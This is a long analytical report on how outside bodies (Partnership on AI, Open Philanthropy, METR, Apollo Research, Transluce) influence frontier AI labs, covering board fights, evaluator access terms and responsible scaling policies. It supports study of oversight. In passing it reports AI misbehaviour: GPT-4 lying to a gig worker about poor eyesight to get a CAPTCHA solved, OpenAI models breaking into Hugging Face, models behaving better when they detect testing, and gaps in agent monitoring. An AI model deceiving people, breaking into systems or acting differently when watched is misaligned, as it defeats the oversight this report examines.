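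Under the guidelines, a developer should do more as its model becomes more capable and more widely available. A version that Partnership on AI (2024) published for frontier models with restricted release adds that the developer should repeat the governance process if an update significantly expands what a released model can do. This is sensible because a company could otherwise test a weak model carefully and then improve it without further checks.

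It is harder to find out whether anyone followed the guidelines. The partnership has studied part of that question by looking at whether developers publish information about the effects of their models after release. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya, examined practices such as sharing usage data and reporting incidents. It drew on more than 30 experts and organisations and collected over 70 examples, according to a summary by the Partnership on AI. A follow-up covered 13 developers and drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) called progress "uneven" and warned that developers increasingly share information privately.

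Both studies measure disclosure, and neither design can show that the guidelines caused it. A developer might publish usage data because the partnership recommended it, because customers asked for it, or because the data make good publicity. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* praises Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models, as an example of leadership. Yet Anthropic is not among the roughly 140 partners listed in Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. Someone from Anthropic sat on the committee that drafted the guidelines, so the guidelines may have influenced the company's practice, or the reverse. Staff who help write a standard often include what their employer already does or plans to do.

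No lab appears to have published an account of delaying, restricting or retesting a model because of these guidelines. The guidelines may have had more effect through governments. In *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the partnership offered its experience to the officials drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It says that it contributed to the drafting, but many other organisations also took part, and the partnership has not shown which provisions came from its text.

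### Synthetic media and data workers

The partnership has better records for its framework on synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. It published the framework in February 2023 with ten founding supporters, and asked supporters to write case studies on how they applied it. By the end of 2024, 16 organisations had written one, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and the BBC. Google and two nonprofits submitted the final round of case studies in 2025.

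These case studies are useful because companies had to describe particular decisions publicly under their own names. They are also weak evidence of influence, since each company chose its own case and wrote its own account. The case study Google submitted to the Partnership on AI is titled "How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure", which credits Google's own research. (Direct disclosure means telling viewers, for example with a visible label, that AI made the content.) The nonprofit Meedan wrote about using its own software to study harmful content about gender in South Asia. It concluded that social media platforms should give researchers more data, which is advice to other companies and not a change that the framework caused.

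A company that had already decided to label AI-generated images could support the framework with almost no extra work and then report its labels as adoption. To rule this out, a case study would need to describe the company's plans before it became a supporter and explain which of them changed because of the framework.

The partnership's most specific claim about a lab concerns data enrichment, the paid work of labelling and checking the data that models learn from. In 2021 it published recommendations on how to treat the people who do this work. *Progress Through Partnership*, Partnership on AI's tenth-anniversary timeline, states that Google DeepMind adopted them in 2022. This is the best candidate for a real change in a lab's practice, because it involves a named company and specific recommendations. But the timeline does not describe what DeepMind did before or what it changed afterwards.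 The recommendations are also about treating workers fairly, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

Other items in the timeline are weaker evidence of the partnership's influence. Meta cited the partnership's norms on publishing research when it released a large language model, OPT-175B, in 2022. People at Meta had therefore read the norms, but they might have released the model in the same way without them. The partnership also says that conversations at its 2019 meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that sets technical standards for recording where media came from. That may be its largest indirect effect on the industry, but the timeline includes no support for the claim beyond the partnership's own statement.

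### Access Now's resignation and other departures

When the international digital-rights organisation Access Now joined in 2019, it warned in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards. It resigned in October 2020, writing in its letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" and complaining of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and concluded that the partnership would never support one.

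Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry's practice takes a long time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that companies had already made "incremental choices" as a result of taking part (*Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*, 2020). As an example, she said Facebook, Microsoft and others had joined a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings). Joining a research contest is a contribution, but it does not require a company to alter a product. Lyons also described work on fairness and transparency that she thought had influenced companies internally, but she declined to name the companies.

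Access Now had its own interest in the dispute, because it was a campaigning group that had failed to win support for its main demand, and it had watched the partnership for only a year. But it had seen the partnership from the inside and had hoped to see it have some influence. Lyons may well have been right about the unnamed companies, and confidentiality may have helped them speak frankly, but it also prevented outsiders from checking this. The founders had promised to publish details of the partnership's discussions, but VentureBeat found that by 2020 the partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers.

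Facial recognition also tested the partnership's tenet on human rights. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the ACLU, another member, was campaigning for bans. The partnership published an educational resource and took no position. In June 2020, during mass protests against racism in policing, both companies said they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to American police. Public pressure is a much more likely cause of this change than the partnership, which had declined to call for it.

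Baidu, the only Chinese member, had left a few months before Access Now did. Knight (2020), in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, reports that the company cited the cost of membership and its weaker finances, and that it hoped to return in 2021. Money may not have been the real reason, since Baidu had reported revenue of $15.4 billion for 2019 and relations between China and the United States were getting worse. Baidu is not on the 2025 list of partners.

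Comparing that list with the one from May 2017 shows some quieter departures. All the founding companies are still there, but of the eight other companies on the 2017 list, only Intel and Sony remain. Fourteen of the 17 nonprofits remain, counting OpenAI. The three missing are Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The lists don't include reasons, and a missing name does not always mean that contact has ended. Salesforce is missing, for example, but the same annual report quotes one of its executives praising a committee on which it works with the Partnership.

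### The ethics-washing argument

Critics of bodies like this one often accuse their members of ethics washing, which means using the appearance of ethical concern to gain credit or avoid demands for real change. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Membership costs a company very little.
2. Companies fund the body and help to govern it, so it has a reason not to criticise them.
3. The body cannot punish members that ignore its guidance.
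4. Members receive public credit for belonging.
5. A company can therefore improve its reputation by joining, while behaving exactly as it did before.

Membership is cheap for a technology giant. Knight divided the partnership's projected revenue of $8.1 million among its 23 corporate members and estimated that each paid a low to middle six-figure sum. The true average was probably lower, because foundations supplied part of the revenue. For Baidu, $350,000 would have been about 0.002% of annual revenue. Smaller companies may feel the cost more. Membership also takes staff time, but neither the fee nor the time would stop Amazon or Google from joining for the sake of appearances.

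The point about funding is only partly right. The partnership accepts corporate money only as general support, so a company cannot pay for a particular study, and foundations provide nearly half of the total. A company's threat to leave could still hurt the partnership. The 2024 tax return implies that about $15 million of the $33 million in gifts since 2020 came from large donors, counting only the part of each donor's giving above roughly $700,000. The return does not identify these donors, and some may be foundations. The partnership has criticised a risk-assessment tool that the US government used to help decide which prisoners to release, but took no position on the facial recognition that two of its founders sold. This pattern would be expected if the partnership avoids offending its funders, but also if its members disagree and it tries to reach consensus. Lyons's explanation was that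 the partnership chooses the issues on which it can have the most effect.

The Partnership on AI has no sanctions for its members, as its co-chairs announced on the first day. Bodies in some other industries can fine or expel members, and the Frontier Model Forum, a later industry-only body, at least sets safety conditions for entry. Penalties would plausibly have led fewer companies to join the Partnership, but a large membership is valuable only if members do something because they belong.

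The weakest premise is that membership earns companies public credit. The launch brought friendly coverage, and Quartz described the partnership as "a show of good faith amongst competitors". But journalists recognized the companies' motives. The same Quartz article reported the lack of sanctions, and Parloff wrote on the first day that the companies wanted to calm people down. Probably few customers have ever chosen a product because its maker belongs to the partnership. Credit with officials may matter more, because a company can present its membership as evidence that it takes responsibility voluntarily.

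Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that a company could use membership as a substitute for change, not that any company did. To show that this happened, critics would need evidence that a company dropped a planned improvement because membership seemed to be enough, or that a government held back a rule for the same reason. The argument does show that membership of the Partnership on AI is almost no evidence of how safely a lab behaves, since a careless company could join as easily as a careful one and stay as long as it paid.

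### The partnership at ten

The partnership's activities have changed more than its powers. It opened a policy programme in 2023, and now advises governments and takes part in international summits. It seems to have kept its promise not to lobby, in the legal sense, because its 2024 tax return lacks the schedule on which American charities report lobbying. In 2025 it gained 13 partners and a European committee, and Helen King of Google DeepMind joined the board. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, described it in the annual report as "a trusted source for industry and policy guidance and accountability". It does provide guidance, but it can hold a company to account only by publishing what it finds.

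Finlay seems aware of the problem. In July 2026, at a United Nations meeting on AI governance, the Partnership on AI announced two projects meant to show whether companies and governments keep their commitments, and she said that the field "does not lack principles" but lacks "proof". The partnership's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) already had the subtitle "Principles to Practice", and the partnership now promises to take responsible AI "from principle to practice at scale" in its second decade.

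One of the projects, the Global AI Progress Hub, invites organisations to describe their own actions and results on a public website. The other is an annual report that will assess whether those actions work. Partners and people from outside the partnership will guide its method. Better assessment is needed. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which examined 186 developers' release reports and 183 later evaluations, found that assessment of matters such as bias, privacy and labour practices remains uneven. But the partnership has not announced any right to see companies' internal records, so its assessors will depend on what companies submit and what outsiders can observe.

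## How do outside nonprofits and labs work together, and who depends on whom?

The Partnership on AI has to rely on what companies choose to tell it. A few other nonprofits work much more closely with the labs. One made a large grant to OpenAI and got a seat on its board, others have supplied directors and trustees, and several now test models from inside the companies' offices. These nonprofits provide money, expertise or a good reputation, and in return they get information and sometimes a vote. They also take on some responsibility for what the labs do next.

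### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant, spread equally over three years, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks, and it wanted a part in how OpenAI approached safety.

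Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI money and an endorsement. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, the lab must have wanted the endorsement. It calculated that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The endorsement was real, but this critique probably underrates the money. OpenAI's backers had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the lab later said it had received about $130 million in donations. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of that.

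Personal ties could also have influenced the funder's judgement. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It also wrote that it relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which labs mattered most, so OpenAI's own employees may have helped persuade it that OpenAI was worth backing.

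Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but no public document appears to answer that question. When Elon Musk left the board in February 2018, Karnofsky became one of four directors, as OpenAI announced at the time. He was still on the board in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. After that, a funder giving $10 million a year had very little leverage. Karnofsky may have improved many decisions in private. He left in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, founded Anthropic with her brother and other former OpenAI staff. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

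### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

A board can remove a lab's chief executive, which no funder or evaluator can do. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. Four of the six directors voted him out: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. D'Angelo and McCauley came from the technology business. Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up, and had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy itself.

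In their statement, the directors accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them but gave almost no details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave. Many of them were expecting at the time to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

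The evidence is mixed on whether the OpenAI board's conflict with Altman was a fight between safety and profit, as people often describe it. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair, concluded that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause. The two accounts are compatible, because directors who don't believe what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety, even if no particular model worries them.

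The affair is much better evidence about power. The directors had full legal authority, but the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them, and OpenAI could not have pursued its mission without staff. The board also weakened its own position by explaining so little. Toner and McCauley later wrote in The Economist that a company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit.

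### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic had published a different design two months before the crisis. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees who own no stake in the company but hold a special class of share that lets them elect directors. Under the original plan, they would at first elect one of five directors and eventually a majority. The first trustees came largely from nonprofits and included the heads of the RAND Corporation and two global health charities.

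Anthropic's trustees give the company their time and reputations, and in return get a say in who supervises it. The first trustees were not fully independent. Christiano was a trustee in 2023 while he ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team had tested Anthropic's models. He and the head of RAND left within about a year, partly because of possible conflicts with government and policy work.

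The trust is best known for appointing directors. It chose Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both are experienced executives, but neither was known for work on AI safety. The trustees may have thought that directors need business experience to challenge management, which is a reasonable lesson from OpenAI's crisis. But a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees would therefore be weakest against an alliance of the company's founders, staff and investors, like the one that defeated OpenAI's directors.

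### People who move between labs, funders and evaluators

Many of the people who check labs used to work at them. Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, built its evaluations team, which became METR. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI until 2024 and now runs an institute that promotes outside audits. A nonprofit that hires such people gets staff who know how labs train models and can recognize what an evasive answer leaves out. Labs also recruit from nonprofits and get employees who already care about safety.

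A drawback of this work is that the nonprofits and labs know each other very well. METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR's staff would often have one by the same standard.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the evaluators' own rules are too weak. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard on the conditions for independent testing. Bak-Coleman objects that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He illustrates this with a hypothetical man who gives his shares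 in a lab to his sister and starts an evaluator with money from their father, who also invests in the lab. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

These are real gaps, and rules on recent jobs and job offers would be easy to write. Rules on friendship are harder, because few people outside the labs' social circle can yet do this work. Even with such rules, a subtler bias would remain, because people who came through the same conferences, funders and employers may agree about the evidence without any pressure from a lab. The selection effect also applies to evaluators, since a lab that invites a sympathetic reviewer can get a favourable review that is sincere.

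Money is less of a problem than it was. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its most recent assessment. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to refuse a lab's money. It still depends on donors, and some of the largest donors in AI safety have also invested in AI labs. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

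### From testing a model to studying a company

The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in March 2023. The team found that the versions it tested could not reliably get money and computing power, copy themselves to new machines or avoid being shut down. In one exercise, GPT-4 asked a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

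The team, now called METR, did a kind of testing for OpenAI that few people then knew how to do. In return, it gained experience and a public role, which soon helped it shape the first company safety frameworks. It also risked readers mistaking a limited test for a certification. The test was limited because the researchers did not have the final version of GPT-4 and couldn't train the model further to see what it might then be able to do. METR has since said that it never meant to claim it had audited anyone.

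Access then improved in stages. OpenAI reported in a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) and the final launch candidates. This addresses one doubt about the White House commitments, whether outsiders would ever see the version released to the public. METR had about three weeks for its tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how well the model could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

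In October 2025 METR went beyond testing a model and reviewed the reasoning about risk in an Anthropic report. METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, each of which shared its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR did not tie this exercise to product launches. The companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could publish it.

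These were all favours that a lab could grant or refuse case by case. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that labs usually give access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that labs can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all want better access, so they have an interest in the matter but also know the contracts.

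The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models strengthened the case for embedding outside evaluators in labs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the problem by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. A lab may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Safety also depends on whether the company monitors all of its models and what it does when one misbehaves, which testing the model alone would not reveal. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

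### The terms of late 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access in September 2026, Dario Amodei said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". In private, both companies wanted significant control over publication, two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator's staff from serving two labs at the same time. Anthropic announced its terms two days after Reuters published its story, and OpenAI followed a month later.

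| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team and time | Six people, with continuing access | Six people for four months | On site for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
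| What the lab may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits | No veto over findings | Restrictions on using what employees say | No published results on internal-only models |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the lab's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.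 The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but OpenAI's interest in buying it makes an independent review awkward.

OpenAI's limits on outside assessors' conversations with employees are stricter than they first appear. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer would probably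 keep quiet under those conditions. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce describes its access at OpenAI as "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It pays for the computing but not for the work. The most serious restriction concerns internal-only models. Transluce will examine at least one but cannot publish anything about it, even though Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release.

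In return, OpenAI's assessors have unusual freedom to describe the limits on their work. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights an essential part of Apollo's own agreement. OpenAI can ask for redactions and publication delays. A short delay lets a company fix a security hole before attackers read about it, but a long one could hold back a warning about a launch until after the launch has happened.

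Anthropic's terms are better on paper, because they let METR's team pursue a question in any direction. OpenAI's terms give several assessors real inside access, so it matters less if one is timid or wrong. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic writes that an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude. It is large enough to survive without that income, but the partnership gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

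### METR's first results from inside Anthropic

METR's first long assessment at Anthropic examined how far the company's models were speeding up the development of their successors, since AI that accelerates its own development could outrun human control. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic for over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR published a week after the work ended.

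METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, so an older agreement may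 explain the difference. METR's next report will show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

With inside access, METR learned something that no outside test could have shown. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version, where the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

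The distinction mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR was therefore willing to contradict Anthropic publicly in a report the company had the chance to redact, although the disagreement was mild because METR accepted the main conclusion. There is still no known case of an embedded assessor telling a lab that a model is too dangerous to use.

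METR's work at OpenAI comes closer to showing a change in practice. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring. This is better evidence than a pledge because an outsider identified specific faults and the company described a specific fix, which a later reviewer can check. However, OpenAI had invited the review and may already have been planning the change. The two have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitoring, so METR may be able to check the fix itself.

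### Subpoenas and a public denunciation

Nonprofits that campaign against a lab have no access to lose, but they face other risks. In 2025 OpenAI was defending a lawsuit from Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. A sheriff's deputy brought one to the home of Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for a small group called Encode. It covered private messages, including some about a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. The head of another small group, The Midas Project, said his subpoena covered records of his contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees.

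OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had joined the case on Musk's side and that the company was entitled to ask who was funding its critics. That was a fair question about a rival's lawsuit, and a short list of donors would have answered it. Encode and The Midas Project said Musk had not funded them. OpenAI's demands for messages about legislation went well beyond that question, and they were a far greater burden on a group with a handful of staff than on OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Other small nonprofits could reasonably conclude that criticism might bring legal bills.

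In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The centre had collected the lab heads' signatures on a statement about extinction risk three years earlier. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

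The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have shared one idea of what a safe company would do. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, also became an adviser to Musk's xAI in 2023, which gives Anthropic's defenders grounds to object, but the central charge does not depend on who makes it. Anthropic warns about self-improving AI, and METR's assessment suggests that the company is moving towards it quickly.

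Anthropic has long answered such criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that careful companies should be at the frontier rather than leave it to careless ones. It now also says that it wants everyone to slow down. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, pointed to Amodei's call for companies to "pace the frontier" and his proposal for a legal speed limit on self-improvement. White wrote that the company had begun taking voluntary steps in that direction. The argument for staying at the frontier is coherent, but it could justify almost any speed, so outsiders need a way to check what the steps are.

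### What access costs an evaluator

A group like the Center for AI Safety can denounce Anthropic partly because, unlike METR, it doesn't need the company's permission to do its work. Bak-Coleman argues that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to write a more favorable report, and that AEF-1 can't remove this reason because the lab controls future access. Labs also choose their evaluators, so a company could drop a harsh one without giving that as the reason, and other evaluators would notice.

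The record so far gives this worry only limited support. METR published the faults in OpenAI's monitoring in October, and OpenAI engaged it for more work in November. METR also contradicted Anthropic on the warning threshold while METR staff had desks at the company. But both labs had promised outside scrutiny shortly before, and dropping METR would have embarrassed them. The findings were also tolerable for a company. A recommendation to cancel a launch worth billions of dollars would be a much harder test of the relationship.

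Critics without access can judge a lab only by what it publishes and how its released models behave. They would not have found the difference between Anthropic's two risk reports. Brundage and colleagues also think that publication cannot replace inspection, and they want rules that make inspectors harder to influence. Their proposals include standard contracts that keep a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor, a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry, and a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

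In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked for years at Open Philanthropy, doubts that anyone can audit these risks yet. Cotra notes that companies do not make standard, precise safety claims that an outsider could verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a company may have trained its models to do well on the existing tests. Evaluators therefore rely heavily on personal judgement, and the wider field can't learn from their verdicts without seeing the evidence.

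Cotra is right about the state of the science, and labs could publish much more about how their models behave without helping a rival to build one. But some evidence would help rivals, including much of what METR saw at Anthropic. For that evidence, the only realistic alternative to an evaluator that depends on the lab is no outside evaluator, which is clearly worse. The dependence would do less harm if someone the lab can't dismiss could read the full report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a start, but that committee belongs to OpenAI's parent organisation.

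The British committee has asked for this kind of check. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to request the unredacted version of METR's report. White refused, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a company can withhold secrets from publication and still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He added that the refusal reinforced concerns that labs put competition ahead of public safety, and gave Anthropic until 11 December to send a confidential copy.

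## How did a nonprofit's proposal become company safety policy, and did it hold?

METR influenced the labs' written policies three years before any lab provided desks for METR's staff. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers of frontier models publish in advance the point at which a model would become too dangerous to build or release without better protection. Anthropic adopted the idea that month. About a dozen companies eventually wrote similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels made parts of the idea compulsory. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding part, a promise to stop if the protection was not ready.

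### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a company promises that a stated safeguard will be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. The company doesn't have to believe that danger is near, because the commitment requires nothing until a model reaches that capability. ARC Evals hoped to attract both people who wanted a moratorium on AI and people who thought it was too early to worry. Lab heads who had declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause could accept a conditional pause that might never take effect.

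For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold at an AI system that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

The company then needs a test of what counts as significant help. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial of its Claude Opus 4 model in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic could not tell whether this put the model over the threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

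If a model crosses the threshold, the company must have two kinds of safeguard ready. The first stops users from getting dangerous help, mainly through classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' messages and the main model's answers and block the harmful ones. The second protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft, because a thief could use them to run the model without any filters.

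Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under such a commitment, a company without adequate safeguards has to pause. Anthropic hoped this would make the whole company take safeguards seriously. For example, if safety filters are three months late, the launch is delayed too, which gives the sales team its own reason to want them finished.

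### From ARC Evals to three labs

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals published its general proposal a week later. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the framework that had inspired its own. This is unusually direct evidence that an outside group changed a lab's commitments, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to credit someone else. But Anthropic was also the easiest lab to persuade, because its founders had left OpenAI with strong views on safety and ARC Evals had already tested its models.

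OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical risk in four areas, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds called critical capability levels.

Anthropic (2026) counts both frameworks as successes of its own policy, which it had hoped would start a "race to the top". The dates fit this account, although Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's policy. The British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and its list of topics began with "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI announced that it was writing a policy a week before the summit. The idea therefore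 probably reached Anthropic's rivals through the British government as well as Anthropic's example.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The signers also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The pause was now part of a joint pledge by Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Anthropic.

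By early 2026, 12 companies, including Anthropic, had adopted frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by then. IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu AI were among the signers that missed the deadline to publish a framework, and they faced no penalty. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, never signed.

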